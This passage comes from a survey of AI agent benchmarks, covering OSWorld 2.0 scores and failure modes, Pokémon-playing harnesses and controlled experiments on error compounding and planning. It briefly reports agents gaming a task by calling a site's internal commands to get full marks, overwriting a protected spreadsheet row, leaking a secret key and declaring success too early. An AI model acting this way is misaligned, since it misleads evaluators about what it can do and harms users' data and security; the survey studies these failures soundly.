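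4. At step 249, it finds the four travel charges in the bank account and compares them with the receipts.
5. At step 274, it writes a short program that puts the evidence into three documents.
6. It starts the form at step 290, enters five expenses, attaches the documents and submits the claim at step 492.

The employee number is hidden at the start, but the instruction's mention of the old report is a clue. The bank records show amounts the agent has already read elsewhere, so it can use them to correct a misreading. The task can also change, because a new email may alter the claim without any sign of this on the expense form. If the documents contradict one another, the agent can find out what is true only by asking the user.

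If the account codes drop out of the model's input before the agent reaches the form, they are effectively hidden from it, even though it has already read them.

This run scored 0.76. The agent entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The claim therefore counts as a failure in the success rate, and an accounts department might well have sent it back.

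### The first results

The table gives results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps per task and each model at the highest reasoning setting tested. In some runs, the model could send several actions before it saw the screen again.

| Model | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | \$72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | \$33.6 |
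| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | \$25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | \$76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | \$35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | \$22.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | \$2.4 |

GPT-5.5 made as much partial progress as Opus 4.7 but completed fewer of the 108 tasks, 13.0% against 18.2%. The gap is only five or six tasks, so another run could easily narrow it.

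Completion fell sharply on longer tasks:

| Time a person needs | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look, because an agent that completes 5% of such tasks would still fail all 17 about 40% of the time.

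Length is also not the only problem, since even the shortest group was far harder than OSWorld-Verified. When limited to one action at a time, Opus 4.8 averaged 190 steps and had a completion rate of 18.5%. If it had kept the same reliability per step as in its 83.5% result over about 30 steps, the compounding-error formula would give a rate of roughly 32%.

Some tasks that people find trivial are hard for agents because agents see the screen through screenshots. On a hotel booking site, for example, an advertisement keeps moving around the page. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the close button and clicks, but by then the advertisement has moved. More careful reasoning doesn't help, because the problem is the delay between the screenshot and the click.

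### How the runs failed

*OSWorld 2.0* also classifies the problems in four models' runs. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs, and people checked the labels. A run can have several problems, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result didn't match the request exactly | 85% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Stopped or declared success too early | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
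| Repeated attempts without getting further | 56% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
| Lost sight of the goal or a requirement | 48% | 54% | 42% | 81% |
| Misread the screen or couldn't use it reliably | 20% | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| Possible fault in the scoring or environment | 43% | 40% | 43% | 31% |
| Ran out of steps or time | 1% | 24% | 12% | 31% |

Grounding errors still occurred in many runs, but they were less common than premature stopping. GPT-5.5 often avoided the screen altogether, so its low figure for misreading it doesn't mean it reads screens more accurately. It worked mainly through code and direct file access in 71% of its runs, compared with 14% for Opus 4.7. That approach can be quick, but it causes other errors. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying data and overwrote a protected row, while Opus 4.7 kept the row intact but missed one of the approvals.

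The figures for stopping and running out of steps help explain why a larger step limit helped only one of the models. With one action per step, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks within 150 steps, 13.0% within 300 and 13.9% within 500, according to the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard that the data company Snorkel AI publishes as a partner of the project. GPT-5.5 completed 13% with each limit. It almost never ran out of steps, so it lacked a signal to continue, such as a check that showed its work was incomplete.

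The row on possible faults shows that 31% to 43% of runs were labeled as having a plausible mismatch between what the agent saw or was supposed to achieve and what the system recorded, for example because a login session had expired. This doesn't prove that the score was wrong in all those runs, but the benchmark may have caused some of the failures.

Agents spent little time on error recovery. The benchmark's designers divided the runs into blocks of five steps and classified each by what the agent was doing. Noticing and repairing errors together took up less than 7% for every model analyzed, including Opus 4.7 but apparently not Opus 4.8. Verification took up another 9.8% on average, and reading the screen 15.5%. The designers conclude that more checking and repair would bring large gains. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and extra time for repairs is of little use to an agent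 that hasn't noticed its mistake. Sometimes agents noticed a problem but continued with the old plan.

Forgetting may be easier to reduce. The designers found that agents often kept early findings only in their compressed reasoning and then lost details such as those in the expense claim. OpenAI has since introduced an experimental alternative to compaction for Astra in its coding tool, Codex. With it, the model keeps notes and can search its earlier history for anything the notes leave out.

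A perfect score does not always mean that the agent did the task well. In the hotel booking task, GPT-5.5 had trouble with the moving advertisement and some unresponsive buttons, so it read the website's code, found the internal booking commands and sent them directly. It got full marks, but the task was meant to test whether an agent can handle a changing screen, and GPT-5.5's score doesn't measure that. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks for publishing a software project but left a secret access key in the published files. A separate safety check found the key, but those checks don't affect the score.

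### Scores since June 2026

Later scores are easy to misread because companies report different measures on different versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score. XLANG Lab also released a new version in August with changes to tasks and grading, and it advises against comparing scores across versions.

OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the August version, covering only the tasks that work without internet access. On the same subset, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. Astra's 72.6% is not comparable with the 20.6% reported for Opus 4.8 in June, because the June figure is the share of tasks completed. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, but on a different version and the full set of tasks. OpenAI does not give a completion rate for Astra, but estimates that it needs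 about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists both measures. These are some of its results with the 500-step limit:

| Model and reasoning setting | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 36.9% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 33.3% | 73.1% |
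| Claude Opus 5, maximum (second entry) | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 20.6% | 54.8% |

Agents can rank differently on the two measures. Opus 5 had a higher partial score on the extra-high setting than on the high setting, but completed fewer tasks.

A more serious problem is that the two entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort differ by 13 percentage points in completion, although their listed settings are identical and the leaderboard gives no reason. Steel.dev attributes the lower score to a run by Snorkel AI. A difference in version could explain the gap, but the leaderboard doesn't show which version each entry used. Completion has clearly risen since June, but it is unclear whether the best listed model completes nearly a third of the tasks or nearly half.

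Some companies' own results need similar care. Anthropic reported a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Steel.dev notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. The software company Simular reported that its agent Sai earned a partial score of 73.0%, slightly above Astra's, but completed only 28.25% of tasks.

Neither tracker lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current agents may well complete more than 44.3% of tasks. The newer results are not broken down by task length, so it is unclear whether agents can now finish the tasks of nearly three hours or more. In June, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fully completed none of these.

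## Pokémon playthroughs and the software around the model, 2025–2026

A complete game of Pokémon takes an agent thousands or tens of thousands of steps, compared with a few hundred for desktop tests. From early 2025, developers had language models play it live on the streaming site Twitch. These runs were informal, usually with one attempt per model and a harness (the software around the model) that changed over time. Still, they let the public watch language-model agents get stuck and recover over unusually long periods, and they started an argument about how much of the agents' success was due to the harness.

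### Why Pokémon

In *Pokémon Red* and the nearly identical *Blue*, the player explores a region of towns, caves and buildings while catching creatures called Pokémon and training them to fight. To finish, the player has to beat eight gym leaders, cross a cave called Victory Road and defeat the champion. The screen shows only the immediate surroundings, but progress often depends on something far away. For example, a tree may block the path until one of the player's Pokémon learns the move Cut.

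Few mistakes in Pokémon are permanent. A player who loses a battle returns to a healing centre and continues, whereas a death in NetHack ends the game. An agent can therefore finish Pokémon by persisting, so the number of steps it takes is more informative than the win.

People have also written a great deal about these games online, so a language model starts with much of the plot and map in its training data, even though it can't see them on the screen.

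### Three harnesses

The best-known streams were Claude Plays Pokémon, by David Hershey of Anthropic; Gemini Plays Pokémon, by Joel Zhang, an independent developer; and GPT Plays Pokémon. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, compare their harnesses as they were in mid-2025:

| Stream | What the model received | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Screenshot, location, squares it could walk on, state of its team | Pathfinder | Notes and summaries in files |
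| GPT | Screenshot, location, state of its team, money, colours of squares | Buttons, a small map it built itself | List of goals, notepad |
| Gemini | Screenshot, positions of objects, which squares it could cross | Pathfinding helper, running code, tools it wrote itself | Notepad, markers on a map |

Much of this was privileged information that the harness read from the game's memory. All three harnesses also paused the game while the model worked out its next move.

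### Gemini and GPT finish first

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes two complete runs of *Pokémon Blue* by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first ended on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours, and Zhang changed the harness whenever the agent ran into difficulties. The second took 406.5 hours, and he did not change it during the run. The second run is better evidence of what the agent could do by itself, although Zhang had already adapted the harness to the game.

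Gemini could not reliably read the Game Boy's pixels, so the harness gave it the important information as text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the agent played about as well as before. Its win is therefore evidence about planning from text and very little evidence about vision.

The harness also included two copies of Gemini with special instructions, one to find paths and one to solve boulder-pushing puzzles. The pathfinder produced routes of up to 50 moves, or 150 in extreme cases.

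OpenAI's o3 finished *Pokémon Red* in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 finished it in 6,470, according to TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI*. OpenAI's models then moved on to *Crystal*, a sequel with twice as much content, as TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* had announced. GPT-5.1 finished *Crystal* in 9,454 steps, which took 108 hours. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) estimates that this is about three times as long as a person needs.

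The same post counts 106,505 steps for Gemini's first run, about sixteen times GPT-5's total. Karten and colleagues point out that the projects had no common definition of a step, so the ratio is not a measure of relative efficiency.

### Claude's long attempt at *Red*

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model on the Claude stream, took about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. The next four Claude models reached the same obstacles faster but got no further in the story.

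Claude Opus 4.5 won all eight badges in late 2025. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* reports that it was stuck in Victory Road after 230,000 steps. One building, where switches open and close barriers, took 112,000 of those steps, nearly half, according to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026). Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps but also got stuck there, for months. Opus 4.7 finally finished the game in May 2026.

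It is hard to say how much of this was due to the model. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots. He also let the model press more buttons per step, so its step count isn't comparable with the earlier ones. But he had previously removed some aids, including a second Claude that checked the first one's decisions. The model's vision had probably improved too, since Opus 4.7 could identify the switches in Victory Road without zooming in.

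Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches Dig, a move that lets a player escape from a cave. Earlier Claude models tended to use Dig when they were stuck, which reset the puzzles they had partly solved. Viewers disagree about how much not having Dig mattered.

### How the agents got stuck

Some failures that looked like vision problems were failures of grounding. In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. According to one viewer, Opus 4.6 could see that the switch looked different from the other squares, but usually mistook it for an item or a decoration. It rarely tried to identify the switch first, so it pushed the boulders around more or less at random.

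Opus 4.5 often missed things it wasn't looking for. It once walked past a tree it needed to cut because it was looking for an open path, then noticed the tree minutes later on its way back. It also spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling a gym blocked by a similar tree and trying to cut through the roof. After another 13,000 steps in other parts of the game, it returned and found the right tree almost immediately.

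Once its input grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The Gemini report calls this observation anecdotal.

Opus 4.7 was better at detecting when it was stuck, but sometimes gave up too soon. For example, when it had trouble in a dark tunnel, it left to get a move that lights up the cave. The detour didn't help, because the harness already marked the walkable squares.

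Agents also played worse when they seemed to be under pressure. Karten and colleagues use the term "panic behavior" when weaker models follow a small mistake in battle with more mistakes and lose games they could still have won. Opus 4.5 made more visual errors close to its goal. After searching for an elevator for hours, it mistook a plain grey wall for the elevator. Sinha and colleagues found that some models made more errors after seeing earlier errors in their input, which suggests a simpler explanation than anything like fear.

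### A false note that lasted 1,800 turns

The clearest case of a persistent memory error comes from *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze Hu's account of an independent project. In an early test, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It followed this note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run.

The harness's memory system helps explain how this can happen. In the version Hu published, the model receives its notes again on every turn, but every 20 turns a short summary replaces the rest of its history. If the character moves, the evidence that movement works soon disappears unless the model writes it down, while the false note stays until the model deletes it.

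If an agent treats a note that it can't move as certain, it assigns a probability of 0 to every state in which movement works. A belief update multiplies that probability, so it stays at 0 whatever the agent observes. If the agent had instead been 99% sure that it couldn't move, seeing itself take one step would have been enough to correct it.

Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as "past guesses, not ground truth" and to test any claim that the game is frozen. The precaution is sensible, but Hu did not run the same model with and without it to measure its effect.

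Mistaken assumptions can also last a long time in stronger models. In an office tower called Silph Co., Opus 4.5 needed a key on the floor, but it treated items on the ground as worthless. It rarely saw the key, and when it did, it often mistook the key for a person, although the harness labelled such objects. The search took just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point.

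Good notes can have just as large an effect. Opus 4.5 left behind the gold teeth that the player must exchange for the ability to push boulders. When it worked out much later that it needed them, it used its notes to return to them quickly. Opus 4.6 wrote down what a boulder switch looks like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

### Playing from screenshots alone

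In 2026, models began to finish Pokémon with far less help. Around March, a Gemini model beat *Blue* without the map, the prepared helpers or the list of squares it could cross, though it could still write its own pathfinding programs. In June, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 had finished *FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, from raw screenshots with no maps or other information from the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed an overlay to interpret the picture, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished *FireRed* with a vision-only harness.

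Anthropic did not publish Fable's step count, cost or number of attempts, so Hu built a similar harness and tested Fable on the start of the game in July. The model received a screenshot and its own notes, and could only press buttons or edit the notes. The game was a Chinese translation and kept running while the model computed. Winning the first badge took Fable 1,785 turns and cost \$65.40. Hu estimates that a complete game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars.

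Hu's logs also show that Fable was relying on a memorised walkthrough. On turn 78, it wrote that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city and bring it back. The game didn't give it this item until turn 219. Hu had told the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon, but an instruction can't remove knowledge learned in training.

In one test on *Crystal*, Fable knew the general plot but failed to cross the first route in 763 turns, which included several restarts. Hu concludes that Fable played *FireRed* better because it remembered that game in more detail. This is plausible, but *Crystal* also has a smaller, coarser picture, so worse vision could be part of the reason. In August, Fable did well on *Sapphire*. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reports that it played faster than in *FireRed* and remembered *Sapphire*'s region as fully as *FireRed*'s.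 The run covered 2,000 turns and cost \$93.87.

A vision-only win therefore shows that a model can read the screen and carry out a very long task, but not that it could find its way through a game it had never read about.

### How much may a harness supply?

Critics of elaborate harnesses argue that maps, pathfinders and helper models handle the hardest parts of the game for the model. Julian Bradshaw, who has compared the Claude and Gemini harnesses, thinks Pokémon is a good test of a model only if the model can play mostly without specialised tools. The best evidence for this view is that Gemini played equally well without images, because a viewer would naturally have assumed it was reading the screen.

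Developers also tend to add help at the points where a model fails. In *Research Notes*, an account of running three models on *Red* in 2025, the developer considers adding a second Claude just to give directions, rather than paying roughly \$1,500 for 50,000 steps to get through one cave. The developer admits that adding the second Claude would be a lot of "spoon-feeding". Labels such as "vision-only" also don't reliably show how much help a model gets. Hu examined nine public harnesses and found that only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, while another never gave it the picture.

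Defenders of harnesses reply that nobody deploys a bare model, and that people use tools too. Human speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, consult guides. In some harnesses, the map fills in only as the agent explores, like one a person might draw on paper. Gemini's pathfinder was itself Gemini, so the model still planned the routes.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the strongest evidence on this side. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and to continue from a summary when the history gets too long. Allowing GPT-5.6 Sol to do both in a set of puzzle games raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. A harness that disables these abilities can make a model look much weaker than it is in normal use.

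I think OpenAI's argument justifies some kinds of help but not others. Notes and summaries would be useful in almost any long task, including one nobody has seen before. A list of safe squares from the game's memory has no equivalent in an unfamiliar building, and a helper with instructions for boulder puzzles is useful only for those puzzles. Testing the whole system makes sense for measuring how well a product works, but to test what the model can do in a new situation, the harness should contain only things that would also be available there.

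Credit is even harder to assign when one AI system helps another. In September 2026, *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported that Jev, which is not a language model, beat the game in under a week. Jev picked its moves from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 gave it guidance when it got stuck.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues organised the PokéAgent Challenge at the 2025 NeurIPS conference to standardise these comparisons. More than 100 teams took part across two tracks.

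In the battling track, agents fought one another in the simulator Pokémon Showdown. Each player chooses from about nine actions per turn without knowing the opponent's choice, and parts of the opponent's team stay hidden until they appear in play. The main rating estimates each agent's strength from its wins and losses, using the same kind of formula that Computer Agent Arena used for users' votes. The top teams all used reinforcement learning or search. Teams that built on the organisers' own reinforcement-learning agents took 13 of the 16 places in the finals.

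Karten and colleagues also compared 16 language models' battling results with their scores on 49 other benchmarks. The average correlation was only 0.45, but the highest was 0.77, which is fairly strong. Their conclusion that battling measures something nearly independent of the other benchmarks therefore goes too far.

The speedrunning track used the first part of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym leader. Agents received the picture and some facts about their team, but not the state of puzzles or the items they held. The score was the share of 15 milestones reached, and agents that reached them all were ranked by time. The game kept running while they computed, so slow models lost time. Six of 22 teams finished. These are some of the results, including the organisers' own agents:

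| Player | Method | Time | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest human | | 18 min | |
| Heatz | Scripts written by a language model, then trained networks | 40 min | 1,608 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1 h 15 min | |
| Average human | | 1 h 22 min | |
| Anthonys | Language model with a harness | 1 h 29 min | |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a harness | 2 h 4 min | 649 |
| Organisers' agent | Gemini 3 Flash with a harness | about 2 h 24 min | |
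| Organisers' agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min | |

Heatz, the winning team, had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a program for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate these programs and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The networks could act much faster than a language model that reasons before each move. Another team, Deepest, used far fewer actions than Heatz but took three times as long, so the ranking would change if the competition counted actions instead of time.

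The competition standardised the game, the milestones and the clock, but teams could choose their own harness, so the leaderboard compares whole systems. Anthonys took the walkable squares from the game's memory. Deepest built its map only from what the agent had seen, but supplied a guide to the game and pictures of important destinations. The organisers' tests of five models in one harness are more useful for comparing models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's results varied widely between runs, which shows that a single run can be misleading.

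Without a harness, the models made almost no progress. They wandered around, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had a pathfinding tool and ran on the same kinds of models, but they also struggled and often misjudged how far they had got in the game. Karten and colleagues conclude that a good harness is essential for any progress.

That conclusion fits the models they tested, but in a later test by Hu, Fable 5 won the first badge of *FireRed* with a very simple harness, using only screenshots, notes and summaries. This took about six hours of real-time play.

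## Experiments that separate the causes of failure, 2025–2026

A Pokémon agent that circles a gym for days may have misread the screen, forgotten what it tried, or planned badly, and a single long run rarely shows which. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead use small artificial tasks in which researchers supply one thing the agent needs, such as the plan or the rules, and check whether it still fails.

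### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task supplies both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so any mistake is one of execution.

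The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the compounding-error formula, a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not reach that failure rate until turn 69. A model that reaches it by turn 15 must have an average accuracy of about 95.5% or lower per turn.

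The models had difficulty keeping a running total up to date while doing something else. Over many turns, they stayed nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They got slowly worse when they kept a running total of numbers they received directly, and much worse when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Errors that cause more errors

Accuracy could fall because the input gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically produce a new one.

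Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but also got worse when it contained errors. This may be because language models learn to predict likely continuations of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

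This contradicts the assumption that steps are independent, but it does not make perfect runs rarer. A run without mistakes has a correct history all the way through, so self-conditioning never starts. What it does is make flawed runs worse. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps until its first error and on 10% of steps after it. Over 100 steps,

$$\Pr(\text{no errors}) = 0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

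The average number of errors is about 4.3, which means an average accuracy of 95.7% per step. Someone who put that average into the formula would predict

$$0.957^{100} \approx 1.2\%$$

The prediction is far too low because errors cluster in some runs. Self-conditioning does the most harm in tasks where an agent could still repair its mistakes, because the agent's accuracy drops just when it needs to recover.

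Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, by contrast, were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations: reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers rather than likely text, and the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in their input. Step-by-step reasoning in ordinary models did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checking took up space in the input and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

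Deleting old turns also helped the ordinary models. This works here because a model needs only the latest total from its earlier turns. It would not work for the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0, where the agent needs account codes it read almost 300 steps earlier.

Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could chain together in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. In September 2025, the number was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, it was six at most for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

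It is less clear how often self-conditioning affects agents in richer environments. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failures annotated by another team and estimated that 48% of those in ALFWorld and 33% of those in a simulated online shop resembled self-conditioning. They searched for labels such as "inefficient plan" and "progress misjudge", but errors with these labels can have many other causes.

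### Discovering the rules

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested almost the opposite situation. Its agents know the goal and the available actions but have to discover how the world works. Each of the four environments has 30 tasks, with a limit of 200 steps in the lights environment and 120 in the others. The table compares people with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest overall of more than 15 models. The trading figures are average profits, and the others are success rates.

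| Environment | What the agent has to discover | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn On Lights | Which lights must be on or off before another one responds | 81.7% | 44.2% | 100% |
| AI Trading | How hidden factors move share prices | +92.6% | +67.7% | +135.5% |
| Energy Dispatch | The cycles in wind and solar output | 25.0% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Repo System | Which versions of software packages work together | 77.5% | 65.8% | 96.7% |

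In three of the environments, telling Gemini the rules removed most of the failures or doubled the profit, so the main difficulty was discovering the rules. In Energy Dispatch, knowing the rules was clearly not enough, though the drop from 30% to 16.7% may be chance, since 16.7% is only 5 of 30 tasks. The agent has to balance demand, cost, carbon emissions and grid stability for 120 days, which is hard to plan even with full information.

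In AI Trading, a simple program that re-estimated the price rules every day by linear regression made an average profit of 197%, about twice what people made and three times what Gemini made. The program had an advantage in this comparison because its programmers knew that the rules were linear.

### Forty-seven failed runs

Xu and colleagues also read 47 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed runs and labelled the problems by hand. A run could have several labels:

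- Exploration (38 runs): the agent settled on a strategy early and did not test its ideas systematically.
- Memory (27 runs): it had found the relevant information but did not retrieve it or give it enough weight later.
- Stagnation (13 runs): it kept repeating invalid actions despite the error messages.
- Planning (2 runs): it could not form a high-level plan.

The 47 runs have 80 labels in total. Exploration and memory account for 65 of them, so at least 18 runs must have had both problems. For example, suppose light 3 responds only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent switches on light 2, then light 3, and concludes that light 3 depends only on light 2. Later, with light 1 on, light 3 stops responding and the agent keeps trying it. The run could get three labels because the agent never tested its theory, may have forgotten that light 1 was off the first time, and is repeating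 an invalid action.

The low count of planning failures depends on a narrow definition of planning. In the standard model of a partially observable world, planning includes deciding what to find out next, so many of the 38 exploration failures would also count as planning failures. Gemini's success rates imply about 190 failures across the three environments that have a success rate, and nearly half of them were in Energy Dispatch. If the 47 runs included few of the Energy Dispatch failures, the count would also understate the difficulty of planning.

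A separate test of memory is hard to interpret. In Repo System, Gemini succeeded in 70.8% of runs when it could see the last 50 turns, 76.7% with 100, 70.0% with 150 and 65.8% with 200. Xu and colleagues conclude that current agents can't reason well over very long histories. But runs in this environment end after 120 steps, so if a turn is one step, the 150-turn and 200-turn settings are identical and the 4.2-point difference between them is chance. The 6.7-point drop from 100 turns to 150 is not much larger, so it may also be chance.

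### Assuming what the agent cannot see

An agent that doesn't know the whole map can guess the missing parts and plan all the way to the goal, or it can plan only as far as it has seen. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the first strategy, called aggressive, with the second, called conservative, in two text worlds with 100 problems each. In Coin Collector, the agent knows which of nine rooms contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. In a five-room version of ALFWorld, the agent has to find an object and move it to another room.

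In some Coin Collector runs, aggressive agents also received statistics about the set of maps, for example that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time. The table shows the average numbers of failed plans and model calls per problem. A plan failed when the simulator rejected one of its moves.

| Model | Conservative | Aggressive | Aggressive with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 failures, 4.2 calls | 3.1 failures, 4.1 calls | 1.5 failures, 2.5 calls |
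| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 failures, 4.4 calls | 2.7 failures, 3.7 calls | 1.5 failures, 2.5 calls |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 failures, 4.5 calls | 2.6 failures, 3.6 calls | 1.6 failures, 2.6 calls |

All the agents in the table solved at least 99% of the problems, so the strategies differ in efficiency rather than success. Guessing without statistics caused about three failed plans per problem and saved less than one call, while guessing with statistics saved about 40% of the calls. In the household world, where aggressive agents could rely on common sense about where people keep things, they needed about a third fewer calls than conservative agents.

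These savings depend on failures being harmless. The simulator rejects a move through a wall and leaves the agent where it was, but a wrong guess in NetHack can end the game. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning only where good prior knowledge is available and mistakes do little harm. They also tried agents that start aggressively and turn conservative after several failures. With DeepSeek-Flash and the statistics, this reduced failed plans from 1.5 to 1.0 per problem and raised calls only from 2.5 to 2.7.

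The comparison leaves out agents that use the statistics to decide which direction to try first but check before relying on them. This may be the best strategy, but the conservative agents never received the statistics they would have needed to use it.

### Probabilities treated as facts

In another version of the experiment, the model described the world in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional planning program, rather than the model, worked out the route. The PDDL file shows exactly what the model assumed, because it has to list every connection between rooms.

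When Huang and colleagues supplied statistics, the models copied many of the likely connections into their files as if they were certain. This is risky even if the statistics are accurate. If a route uses three connections that each have an independent 85% probability of existing, the whole route has only a 61% probability of existing. The models' behavior is partly due to the file format, which allows a connection to be included or left out but not assigned a probability.

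Better evidence that models give statistics too much weight comes from cases where they already had the facts. The statistics were useless to models that had the complete map, but adding them lowered success from 100% to 94% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 98% to 91% for Gemini-3-Flash. When the map was hidden, Gemini sometimes put a statistically likely connection back into its file after observing that it didn't exist. Huang and colleagues tested only accurate statistics, so the harm from wrong ones is unknown.

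The planning program did not make the agents more reliable. In the household world, agents that used it solved 63% to 75% of the problems with DeepSeek-Flash and 26% to 30% with Qwen, compared with 98% to 100% when the models planned directly. Even a perfect planner is of little use when it receives a wrong description. When DeepSeek-Flash used the conservative strategy in Coin Collector, about 96% of its failed attempts happened because its file still placed the agent in an earlier room. The models that lost track of a running total had likewise not updated their record of the current state.

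### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the Belief-State Engine, their separate program for tracking probabilities, with GPT-4o on a classic problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other costs 100. After a single reading, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of

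$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

so the agent should listen again. After two readings that agree, the probability rises to 97% and the expected value to about +6.7.

GPT-4o opened a door immediately in every game when it saw only the latest reading or kept a description of its beliefs in words. It won 32 of 40 games in each condition. When given the engine's probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door and won 38 of 40. The probabilities clearly changed its behaviour, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the same set-up won only 21 of 25 games in a second batch.

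In a larger task with 64 hidden states, where the agent scans and attacks six simulated computers, the engine made no clear difference to the score. The agent that described its beliefs in words had the highest average score, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

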